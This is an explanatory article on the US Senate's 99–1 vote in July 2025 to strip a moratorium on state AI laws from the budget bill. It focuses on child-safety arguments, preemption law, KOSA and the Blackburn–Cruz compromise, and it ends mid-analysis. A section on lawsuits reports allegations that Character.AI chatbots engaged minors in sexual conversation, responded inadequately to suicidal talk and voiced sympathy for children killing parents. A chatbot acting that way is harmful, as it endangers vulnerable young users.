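# Child safety and the Senate's 99–1 vote against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

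## State AI laws and children's online safety before May 2025

On 1 July 2025, the United States Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a moratorium that would have stopped or discouraged states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws. The moratorium would have lasted ten years in its first form and five in a late draft. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved the amendment and gave protecting children as a main reason. State attorneys general and parents' groups had made the same argument in the preceding weeks. Apart from child safety, the vote preserved states' power to legislate on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models, which California and New York used before the end of the year to enact SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

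Most American law on AI before the vote came from the states. In 2024 alone, 41 states passed 107 laws dealing directly with AI, according to a New York University count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Few of these laws placed major requirements on the companies that build AI models. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, seventeen regulated AI in political advertising, and three limited the use of a person's likeness or voice. Only Colorado passed a broad statute, which deals with discrimination by systems that make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing.

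Laws protecting minors went beyond generated imagery. In 2024, New York barred social media companies from using under-18s' personal data to select their feeds by algorithm unless a parent consents. The law covers recommendation algorithms, not chatbots, but a broadly written federal ban on state rules for automated systems could reach it too. In May 2025, frontier-safety laws, which require developers of the most capable models to reduce or disclose catastrophic risks, existed only as bills. The best known was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024.

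Much of the enforcement falls to state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states. *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists advising state agencies, suing on the state's behalf, protecting consumers and proposing legislation among their usual duties. They also often litigate whether federal law has displaced the state law they are trying to enforce, and the association's page on *Preemption* ranks that question among the most important they take to court.

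### Preemption and its precedents

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law. Courts can infer preemption when federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, when nobody could comply with both laws, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals. Congress can limit preemption with a savings clause, which protects named kinds of state law. In the AI debate, such an exemption is usually called a carve-out.

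People who favor broad preemption tend to cite uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that state officials are closer to the voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. Subject-matter preemption, which displaces state law only on the topics the federal law covers, can often give both sides part of what they want. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) recommends this approach for AI. A federal law on whistleblowers in AI companies, for instance, would displace state whistleblower laws and leave other state laws in place.

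When Congress has preempted state laws, it has usually set a federal rule in their place. In the late 1980s, many states were considering laws on food labels, and manufacturers who feared having to follow many different ones lobbied for a single national standard. Congress passed one, but made it strict and let the states enforce it. Similarly, in the 1960s, after California set the first limits on exhaust emissions and other states began to consider their own, car makers went from opposing regulation to asking for a national rule. Congress authorized one in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, with an exception for California. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from these cases that preemption succeeds only if supporters of regulation strike a bargain with an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule. Supporters of regulation have no reason to vote for a bill that overrides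 state laws without regulating anything itself.

One awkward precedent is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while also cutting back federal regulation of them. But as Bullock points out, the act affected only a small part of state aviation law. States continued to license pilots, zone the land around airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. Congress had also regulated air travel for decades by then and knew fairly well what it was giving up. The moratorium would have covered almost every state law written specifically for AI, at a much earlier stage in the technology's development.

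Lawyers disagree about whether Congress may bar states from regulating a field without regulating private conduct there itself. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court's decisions as forbidding this. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation reads the leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA*, differently and concludes that broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea but within Congress's power. The moratorium never became law, so no court had to choose between these readings.

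### Blackburn and the Kids Online Safety Act

Children's online safety was the field where Congress had tried hardest to write a national rule, and Blackburn had led much of the effort. In 2021 she was the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee that heard Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testify about the company's internal research on Instagram and teenagers. Blackburn and the subcommittee's chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, according to The Record's *Compromise kids online safety bill unveiled by House leaders, with key omission*.

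KOSA's central provision is a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable measures against specified harms. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), the version introduced in May 2025, would apply this duty to social platforms, messaging apps, video streaming services and online games that minors are likely to use. They would have to exercise reasonable care in designing any feature that increases the time or activity of users under 17, such as infinite scrolling, autoplay or notifications. The harms include suicidal behavior, eating disorders, clinically diagnosable depression and anxiety linked to compulsive use, sexual exploitation, severe harassment, and the sale of drugs or alcohol. A platform would breach the duty only if a reasonable person would agree both that the harm was foreseeable and that the design feature contributed to it.

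KOSA would also require platforms to turn on their most protective settings by default for users they know to be minors, let those users turn off personalized recommendations, and give parents tools to restrict purchases and screen time. Platforms would have to respond to a report of harm to a minor within 10 days, or within 21 days if they have fewer than ten million monthly users in the United States.

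The Senate passed KOSA in July 2024 in a package with a children's privacy bill. The vote was 91–3, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. In September the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7891* (2024), which still contained a duty of care. Republican leaders never brought it to the floor. The Verge's *Dozens of states ask Congress to un-doom the Kids Online Safety Act* attributes the delay to worries about online censorship. Some civil liberties groups had raised a related objection, that the duty of care might violate the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). A platform that has to prevent anxiety or eating disorders may find it safest to remove lawful posts about them.

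The sponsors had been narrowing the bill in response for some time. The 2022 text imposed a duty to act in a minor's best interests and covered harms from "materials on, or engagement with, the platform", which plainly included what other people wrote. The 2025 text applies the duty to design features, leaves minors free to search for whatever they like, and bars the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. These changes answer much of the objection but not all of it, because a recommendation system is a design feature whose function is to choose which speech users see.

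In November 2024, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee led a letter from 32 state attorneys general urging congressional leaders to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) before the session ended. *AGs Aren't Kidding about KOSA* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2024) counted 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats among them. Many were already investigating or suing Meta and TikTok, according to *TN AG Leads 31 State Attorneys General Urging Congress* (Tennessee Attorney General's office, 2024). They also asked Congress to guarantee that KOSA would not preempt stronger state laws, a request that *AG James Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (Hudson Valley Press, 2024) connected with New York's law on addictive feeds. Six months before the moratorium appeared, then, attorneys general of both parties had asked Congress to let states go further than federal law in protecting children. The session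 ended in January 2025 without a House vote on KOSA.

Blackburn's other interest in AI was protecting musicians in her home state. Nashville is a center of the recording industry, and its singers and songwriters feared that software would imitate them without permission or payment. In March 2024 Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which extended the state's protection of a person's name and likeness to the voice. Blackburn co-sponsored a federal counterpart, the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. When the moratorium came before Congress, both this bill and her bill on children's online safety were stalled, and her constituents depended on state law in the meantime.

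### The first lawsuits over companion chatbots

KOSA was written with social media in mind. It defines an online platform as mainly a community forum where people share things with each other. A companion chatbot, an AI system designed to hold continuing, personal conversations with a user, does not fit that definition easily. By the spring of 2025, lawsuits had made these chatbots a public issue.

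In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google over the company's Character.AI service, which lets users talk with invented characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at the age of 14 after months of conversation with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. The complaint alleged that the company had marketed a dangerous product to children, that the chatbot had drawn Sewell into sexual and romantic exchanges, and that the service lacked adequate safeguards when he talked of killing himself. Two families in Texas sued in December. One alleged that after their autistic 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other alleged that the service had exposed their daughter to sexualized conversation from the age of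 nine. That month Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, opened an investigation into Character.AI and other companies over their treatment of minors.

No court had yet ruled on whether these allegations were true. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

The families relied on product liability, negligence and bans on deceptive practices, which are generally applicable laws, meaning they cover conduct whether or not AI is used. A moratorium that spared such laws could allow suits like Garcia's to continue while still blocking state statutes written for chatbots. Legislators were starting to write such statutes, including one that California state senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025.

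### SB 1047 and the push for preemption

The companies that asked Congress to override the states were concerned with other legislation. SB 1047, by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Developers would have had to test these models for safety, be able to shut down those under their control, and file their safety plans with the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Wiener told KQED that the bill was meant to prevent harms such as someone using a model to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon.

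Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after heavy lobbying by the industry. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he rejected the view that California should leave the subject to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Child safety measures fared better than the vetoed bill. Newsom had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that month, including some against AI-generated sexual images of children.

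The veto of SB 1047 left no frontier-safety law in force in any state, but it came with an invitation to try something narrower. Legislators in California and New York did so in 2025 with the bills that became SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The episode also showed the industry what one large state could do. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, says SB 1047 was probably a major inspiration for the preemption campaign. The policy analyst Adam Thierer had proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024, while the bill was before the California legislature. Early in 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked the Trump administration for some form of preemption. Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to override state restrictions on developing models,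 and the trade group TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Either request, taken literally, would have left state laws on deepfakes of children in place.

Even Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a leading supporter of preemption in Congress, expected to offer the states a federal rule in exchange. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he told a technology conference in February 2025.

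### Reconciliation

A bargain of that kind would have needed Democratic votes, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation bills, which carry out the annual budget plan, are an exception. The law caps debate on them at 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass them. The majority party therefore has a strong incentive to add other measures it wants to these bills. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), counts 29 reconciliation bills since 1980, of which 24 became law.

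The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, is meant to stop this by letting any senator object to "extraneous" matter. Two of its six tests apply directly to a ban on state AI laws. A provision fails if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or if the change is merely incidental to a policy that has little to do with the budget. The first test has an exception for the terms and conditions of federal payments, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). This is why senators later tied the moratorium to BEAD, the federal program of broadband grants. A successful objection removes only the words objected to, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

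The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on the chamber's rules, advises on which provisions comply with the Byrd rule. Most of this review happens before the bill reaches the floor, when staff go through the text with the parliamentarian and rewrite or drop provisions that would break the rule. The process is nicknamed the "Byrd bath". Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that he had thought preemption was too plainly a policy proposal to survive that review.

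Even if a provision survives, senators can still strike it by amendment. The 20-hour limit applies only to debate, so senators can keep offering amendments after the time runs out, typically with two minutes of explanation before each vote. This "vote-arama" often runs through the night. It gives any senator a chance to force a recorded vote on a single provision in a bill of hundreds of pages. An amendment to strike a provision ordinarily needs only a simple majority, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, four Republicans would be enough.

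## May and June 2025: the ten-year ban and the objections about children

On 11 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the Republican budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The committee approved the text on 13 May, according to the timeline in Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). The same section of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI, which loosely tied the moratorium to the federal budget. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reports that Obernolte argued at the committee's hearing that the spending made no sense if a thousand pending state bills could become law, because no agency working in every state could comply with them all.

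### The House text

The House passed *H.R. 1* on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, as Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. For ten years from enactment, the bill would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws, but neither existing laws nor new ones could have been enforced until 2035.

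The definitions made the ban very broad. The drafters took their definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, according to the law firm DLA Piper. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that uses AI "in whole or in part", so a product with a single AI component would qualify. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI whose "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, replaces a person's decision or materially influences it. This definition would cover ordinary credit scoring, because it includes statistical modeling and data analytics, which are much older than most of what people now call AI.

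The bill exempted any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws that made it easier to use AI, but only if they met three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up procedures such as permits and zoning. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, including those on design, performance, data handling or civil liability, unless they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

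The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a literal reading would not exempt a state's ban on deceptive practices, because its purpose is not to promote AI. Defenders of the bill could reply that such a ban doesn't regulate AI and so needs no exemption. Both readings are possible, and a court would have had to choose between them.

The committee's first text did not include the criminal exemption. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* lists it among the changes made before the House vote, along with the limit to systems "entered into interstate commerce". State laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material are typically criminal laws, so prosecutors could have kept using them. But the exemption did not cover civil suits, which attorneys general use for much of their consumer protection work.

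Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, posted on 3 June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. The bill had passed by one vote, so a single Republican switching to no would have defeated it.

### How the ban could reach feeds and chatbots

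The text of the House moratorium does not mention children or social media. The worry that it would block laws on social media feeds came from its definition of an automated decision system. A typical feed gives each post a score, based on what the user has watched or liked, and shows the highest-scoring posts. The score is a simplified output derived from machine learning, and it replaces a choice the user would otherwise make about what to look at next. New York's 2024 law on minors' feeds restricts the use of such a system. The law would also be hard to defend as generally applicable, because it is entirely about recommendation algorithms.

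The definition did not limit "human decision making" to decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. New York could have argued that the phrase had this narrower meaning and excluded a teenager's choice of the next video, since people often use "automated decision" that way. But a platform facing a lawsuit would have had every reason to point to the definition's wording.

There was less doubt that the ban covered chatbot laws, since a chatbot is an AI system on any definition. New York had also passed a law on companion chatbots, which state legislators cited in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 15 May (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium*). A law that specifies how a chatbot must respond when a user mentions suicide, or requires it to remind users that it is not a person, imposes a design or performance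 requirement of the kind the federal bill barred. The same prohibition would have applied to California's pending chatbot bill.

Lawsuits like Megan Garcia's were safer because they relied on generally applicable law. But the House text protected such a law only if it treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions, and it is not obvious what else is comparable to a chatbot playing a television character. The Senate's first draft removed some of this doubt. Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) shows that the draft dropped the comparison and named common law, the rules that courts develop through their decisions, as an example of generally applicable law. Families already in court could probably have continued, but states would have lost the power to set rules for chatbots before a child came to harm.

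### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

A plain ban on enforcing state laws changes no federal spending, so it was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a version built around the $42.45 billion BEAD program of broadband grants. It added $500 million to the program, let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and barred the Commerce Department from committing any of the program's money to a state that enforced its AI laws. The draft still forbade states to enforce such laws for ten years, although Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described the funding condition as replacing the House ban. The draft also left out the House exemption for criminal penalties.

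The parliamentarian ruled on 21 June that the provision could stay in the bill. The committee then changed the wording further and published the approved text on 25 June. *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (Axios, 2025) reported that this text no longer used the word "moratorium". On 26 June, Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian now thought the text might break the rules and had advised Cruz to rewrite it, according to an update to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (Center for American Progress, 2025). Cruz's committee released another version on 27 June, and the parliamentarian approved it the same day. Cruz said "the issue is settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

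Senators disagreed about how much money a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake. A summary from his Senate Commerce Committee, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, described the pause as voluntary and said a state that took none of the new money would have no conditions to meet. His office told Broadband Breakfast (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025) that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this, because the government had already legally committed all the older BEAD funds to the states. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied in its *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the text held the full $42 billion hostage and would probably produce a nationwide moratorium.

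The wording published on 25 June favored Cantwell. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, went through it clause by clause:

- The text withheld money "made available to carry out this section" from any state that did not comply. The section in question was the statute that created BEAD, so the phrase covered the whole program.
- The condition applied to expenditures as well as to new commitments. A state might therefore have had to comply before it could spend money that the government had promised it earlier.
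- Every state had to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying, whether or not it wanted the new money. If the agency running the program rejected the certification, it could stop the state's funding or cancel the commitment altogether.

The agency had obligated the original funds but paid out very little, because it had not yet approved the states' final spending plans. It could also have held up those approvals until a state agreed to the pause. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the agency, posted on the same day that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". This gave opponents more reason to worry, because a program that states were free to refuse could not do that.

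The 27 June rewrite fixed nearly all of these problems. The Center for American Progress acknowledged this but still found one phrase about the new appropriation ambiguous. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that if a state took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law, the Commerce Department could still cancel its older BEAD funds too. Cruz's office accepted this point. The claim that all $42 billion was exposed was therefore a fair reading of the text for most of June, but by the end of the month only states that joined the new program were clearly exposed. Cantwell kept making the broader claim about the five-year draft that followed.

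### The case for a moratorium

The case for the moratorium begins with the fact that a company usually sells the same AI model in every state. If building a separate version for each state costs too much, the company will follow the strictest rules everywhere, and the state that wrote them will in effect govern people who cannot vote there. Cruz's committee argued that no single state should have this power. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) notes that critics already make the same complaint about California, and that businesses blame the state's 2018 privacy law for heavy compliance costs nationwide.

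The number of bills made the problem look urgent. The National Conference of State Legislatures, or NCSL (2025), which opposed the moratorium, counted about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico that year. Obernolte's figure of 1,000 was almost twice as high. Most bills fail, but a company has to track the ones that might pass. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that they would suffer most, because a firm with a very small budget cannot keep up with fifty sets of rules, while a large competitor can hire lawyers to do it.

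Supporters also argued that the United States was in a race with China and could lose it by burdening its own developers. Google called the moratorium an important first step toward protecting national security and keeping America's lead in AI. This argument is strongest against laws on how companies develop their models, such as the vetoed SB 1047, because those could slow research. It is weaker against a law on how a chatbot may talk to a 13-year-old. The committee's summary named no state law that had held back an American developer.

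Finally, supporters wanted to give Congress time. At a House hearing in March, Obernolte had warned that Congress had limited "legislative runway" before the states got too far ahead, and he regarded a moratorium as a stopgap. His concern was reasonable because once many states have their own laws, a federal standard must override all of them, and each has defenders in Congress. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the pause a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of passing it quickly.

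But the bill did not require Congress to set national standards during the ten years. The prospect of differing state laws had led food and car makers to ask for national standards, and a ten-year ban on enforcement would have removed that pressure. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who was open to preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework but objected that this proposal did not include one. Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) reports that six attorneys general, in a letter of 23 June about privacy, also thought the fear of a patchwork was overstated, because states often work together and build on one another's laws.

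In the Senate version, Cruz had to tie the pause to federal money to satisfy the Byrd rule, but the more freely states could refuse that money, the less the provision would have reduced the patchwork of state laws. If the pause was as voluntary as Cruz described, California could have turned down its share of the $500 million and kept regulating, and companies would still have had to follow the strictest state. The pause was not meaningfully voluntary if California could not afford to refuse.

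Cruz's committee responded directly to the objections about children, stating that the program would not affect a state's "tech-neutral" laws, including those on child online safety and child sexual abuse material. This answered concerns about laws that apply to every website, or to every abusive image however it was made, but not about laws written specifically for chatbots, AI-generated images or recommendation algorithms, which were the ones that parents' groups and many state legislators were trying to protect.

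### The attorneys general's letter of 16 May

The attorneys general objected three days after the committee vote and six days before the bill passed the House. Most accounts put the number who signed their joint letter at 40, but PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) puts it at 49. The letter has 40 signatures, from 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands, and the list in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025) matches them.

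The Republicans who signed included the attorneys general of Ohio, Arkansas, Utah, Virginia and Tennessee. Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti had led the 2024 letter in support of KOSA. Ken Paxton of Texas did not sign, although he had been investigating Character.AI's treatment of minors since December.

The attorneys general wrote mainly about consumer protection and the role of the states. They called the effect of the moratorium "sweeping and wholly destructive" and thought it irresponsible to stop all state action and remove state protections without setting any federal rules. They argued that states had developed their laws over years, with advice from consumers and industry, and would need to respond to problems nobody could yet foresee. The dangers they described included explicit material, election interference, deception, exploitation and harassment.

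None of this was specifically about children. AI-generated explicit material comes closest, since many of its victims are minors, but the joint letter does not mention child sexual abuse material. Kwame Raoul of Illinois brought that up in his own press release. Phil Weiser of Colorado, in a separate letter titled *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, described meeting parents who had lost children to suicide or overdose, and gave this as evidence that harms from AI-based technology were already appearing.

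The letter is good evidence that law enforcement officials of both parties opposed the moratorium, but weak evidence that child safety was their main reason. They may have felt no need to single out children because the ban threatened nearly everything they did about AI. When 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress about a later proposal in November, they did name children among the people most at risk.

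### State legislators and Republican governors

On 3 June, 260 state legislators sent Congress their own letter. They came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a Republican in the South Carolina House, and Liz Larson, a Democrat in the South Dakota Senate. Guffey had campaigned for the Take It Down Act, the new federal law against nonconsensual intimate images.

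The legislators mentioned young people once, in a sentence about new online threats that also covered scams against the elderly and the difficulties of workers and artists. They also listed state laws on transparency, government purchasing and health care that the moratorium would block. Their central argument was that Congress had failed for years to deal with the harms of social media, so stopping the states until Congress acted on AI would set back protection and weaken the enforcement already under way. This argument applied especially to children, since KOSA had been before Congress for more than three years.

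Republican state lawmakers objected more explicitly as the Senate vote approached. *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement* (Swift and Whitford, 2025) reported that on 26 June a group from six states, including Montana and South Carolina, denounced the funding condition as harmful to consumers, particularly children. The lawmakers also argued that it violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government.

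The next day, 17 Republican governors asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to remove the provision. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the effort, according to her office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*. The governors supported the rest of the bill and agreed that the country had to compete with China in AI. They objected that Congress was taking away states' power to protect their citizens, and doing so without a proper public debate.

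The governors' letter mentions children in one example, Arkansas's ban on creating sexually explicit AI images of real people, "especially children". It also cites Arkansas's rules on copyright and likeness and a Utah law that requires companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. Bill Lee of Tennessee, Blackburn's governor, signed the letter.

Attorneys general or Republican governors from 46 states had now signed at least one of the two letters opposing the moratorium. The exceptions were Florida, Kentucky, Texas and West Virginia. This probably mattered to Republican senators as much as any particular argument, because officials of their own party were telling them the provision would hurt their states.

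### Parents and child-safety groups

Organizations concerned with children had been working against the moratorium since at least early June. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, and Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology, helped organize the legislators' letter. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Transparency Coalition and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group. Conservative family groups also opposed the moratorium. Cantwell's list of opponents, published on 25 June, included the Institute for Family Studies and the National Association of Evangelicals, along with labor unions and civil rights organizations.

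These groups made their fullest statement about children on 27 June, in a letter to the leaders of both chambers. The letter had about 140 signatories, led by Encode, Common Sense Media, Young People's Alliance and Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children. The others included ParentsSOS, ParentsTogether Action, several foundations that parents had set up in memory of a child, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Megan Garcia. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, state family-policy groups from Arizona and Minnesota, the NAACP and a national teachers' union also signed.

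Unlike the officials, they focused on children. They described AI companions that sent minors sexual content and encouraged self-harm, and recommendation systems that showed them videos about eating disorders. They cited a survey in which 15 percent of high school students knew of a classmate who had been a victim of AI-generated sexual images. They said the last decade of social media had shown that waiting does harm. In their view, the exemption for generally applicable laws would save few if any state laws, because legislators were writing the new protections specifically for AI.

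The survey figure measures how many students had heard of a victim, not how many were victims, so a single well-known case in a large school could account for many of the answers. The letter did not show that state laws had reduced any of these harms, and most of those laws were too new for anyone to know whether they had. It argued that the harms were growing and that Congress had no substitute ready, and both claims were hard to dispute.

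The groups' examples of threatened measures also included whistleblower protections, which have little to do with chatbots or feeds but matter a great deal for oversight of the companies building the most capable models. Encode had an interest in both child safety and oversight of these companies, having cosponsored SB 1047 in California the year before. Groups worried about catastrophic risk and groups worried about children both wanted the Senate to remove the whole provision. An exemption for child-safety laws would have met the main concern of many parents' groups but left frontier-safety laws blocked.

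By 25 June, three Republican senators had said they opposed the provision: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If every Democrat voted with them to strike it, they would need one more vote. After a committee hearing that morning, Cruz called out to Blackburn, and the two went into a side room for about twenty minutes. Blackburn declined to answer a reporter's questions on the way out.

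## 29 June 2025: the compromise and its exemption for child-safety laws

During the last week of June, Blackburn proposed to Cruz that the pause be shorter and exempt certain state laws, according to Axios' *Blackburn to offer amendment to strip AI pause from budget bill* (2025). On Friday, 27 June, her spokesperson said that repeated attempts to work with Cruz had been "to no avail" and that Blackburn would offer an amendment to strike the provision. On Sunday, 29 June, Blackburn announced a deal, and Axios reported that she had dropped her amendment.

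Tennessee's ELVIS Act had been one of the points in dispute. On 26 June Cruz insisted that his existing text did "not impact in any way" that law, Privacy Daily reported in *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Among other Republicans, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted to see whether Cruz and Blackburn could resolve the dispute, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she would probably side with Cruz if he was right about laws like Tennessee's. A deal that satisfied Blackburn might therefore have won more votes than hers alone.

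Blackburn said in a statement, printed in The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*, that the new text would exempt state laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She also said she looked forward to working with Cruz on KOSA and a federal privacy law in the coming months. The deal was a retreat from her position at an earlier hearing on deepfakes, where, according to Tech Policy Press, she said that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it passed "something that is federally preemptive". Under the deal, the moratorium would come first, with no guarantee that a federal law would follow.

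### What the draft changed

Blackburn submitted the text that day as amendment 2602, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Her office's draft, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, kept the broad definitions of the earlier versions.

The compromise cut the pause from ten years to five. The pause would have run from the day the budget bill became law, regardless of when a state took the money, so a state that accepted its share in 2027 would have been bound for about three more years. As in the 27 June version, the pause would have bound only states that took some of the new money, and those states would have risked their older BEAD grants if they broke it.

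A state law would be exempt from the pause if its primary purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. It would also be exempt if it placed no substantive requirement on AI, except one that came from federal law or a generally applicable law. Joining these conditions with "or" instead of "and" removed the earlier doubt about ordinary consumer protection laws.

The drafters then added examples of generally applicable law: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their identity), and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The list ended with "a body of common law", which had been the only example in the 5 June text published by Transparency Coalition.

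To be exempt, a law also had to be one that may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader underlying purposes. The first draft had no such test, and the new one defined neither "undue" nor "disproportionate". Cruz may have wanted the limit because, without one, a state could have called almost any rule on AI a child-safety measure.

The list was also weak because it began with "such as", which made its items examples of generally applicable law rather than separate exemptions. A court could have decided that a child online safety law qualified only if it also covered products without AI, and rejected one that didn't without considering the question of burden. Tennessee or any other state could have replied that Congress had declared these laws generally applicable by listing them.

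The draft also still lacked the House bill's exemption for criminal laws. A prosecutor enforcing a state ban on AI-generated abuse images would therefore have had to rely on the listed exemption for child sexual abuse material, which applied only if the law did not place an undue burden on AI. For these prosecutions, the new exemption was weaker than the one the House had passed, although few judges would call such a ban an undue burden.

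### The Institute for Law and AI's reading

The same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published *The AI Moratorium*, a detailed legal critique for the Institute for Law and AI. They concluded that the draft would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about.

Arnold and Bullock's argument starts with grammar. The condition about burdens follows a long list that ends with common law, so it could apply to the whole list or only to the last item. They acknowledged that courts have trouble with qualifiers in this position. But a comma separates the condition from "a body of common law", and they took this as strong evidence that the condition applies to the whole list. Without the comma, the condition would more naturally apply to common law alone.

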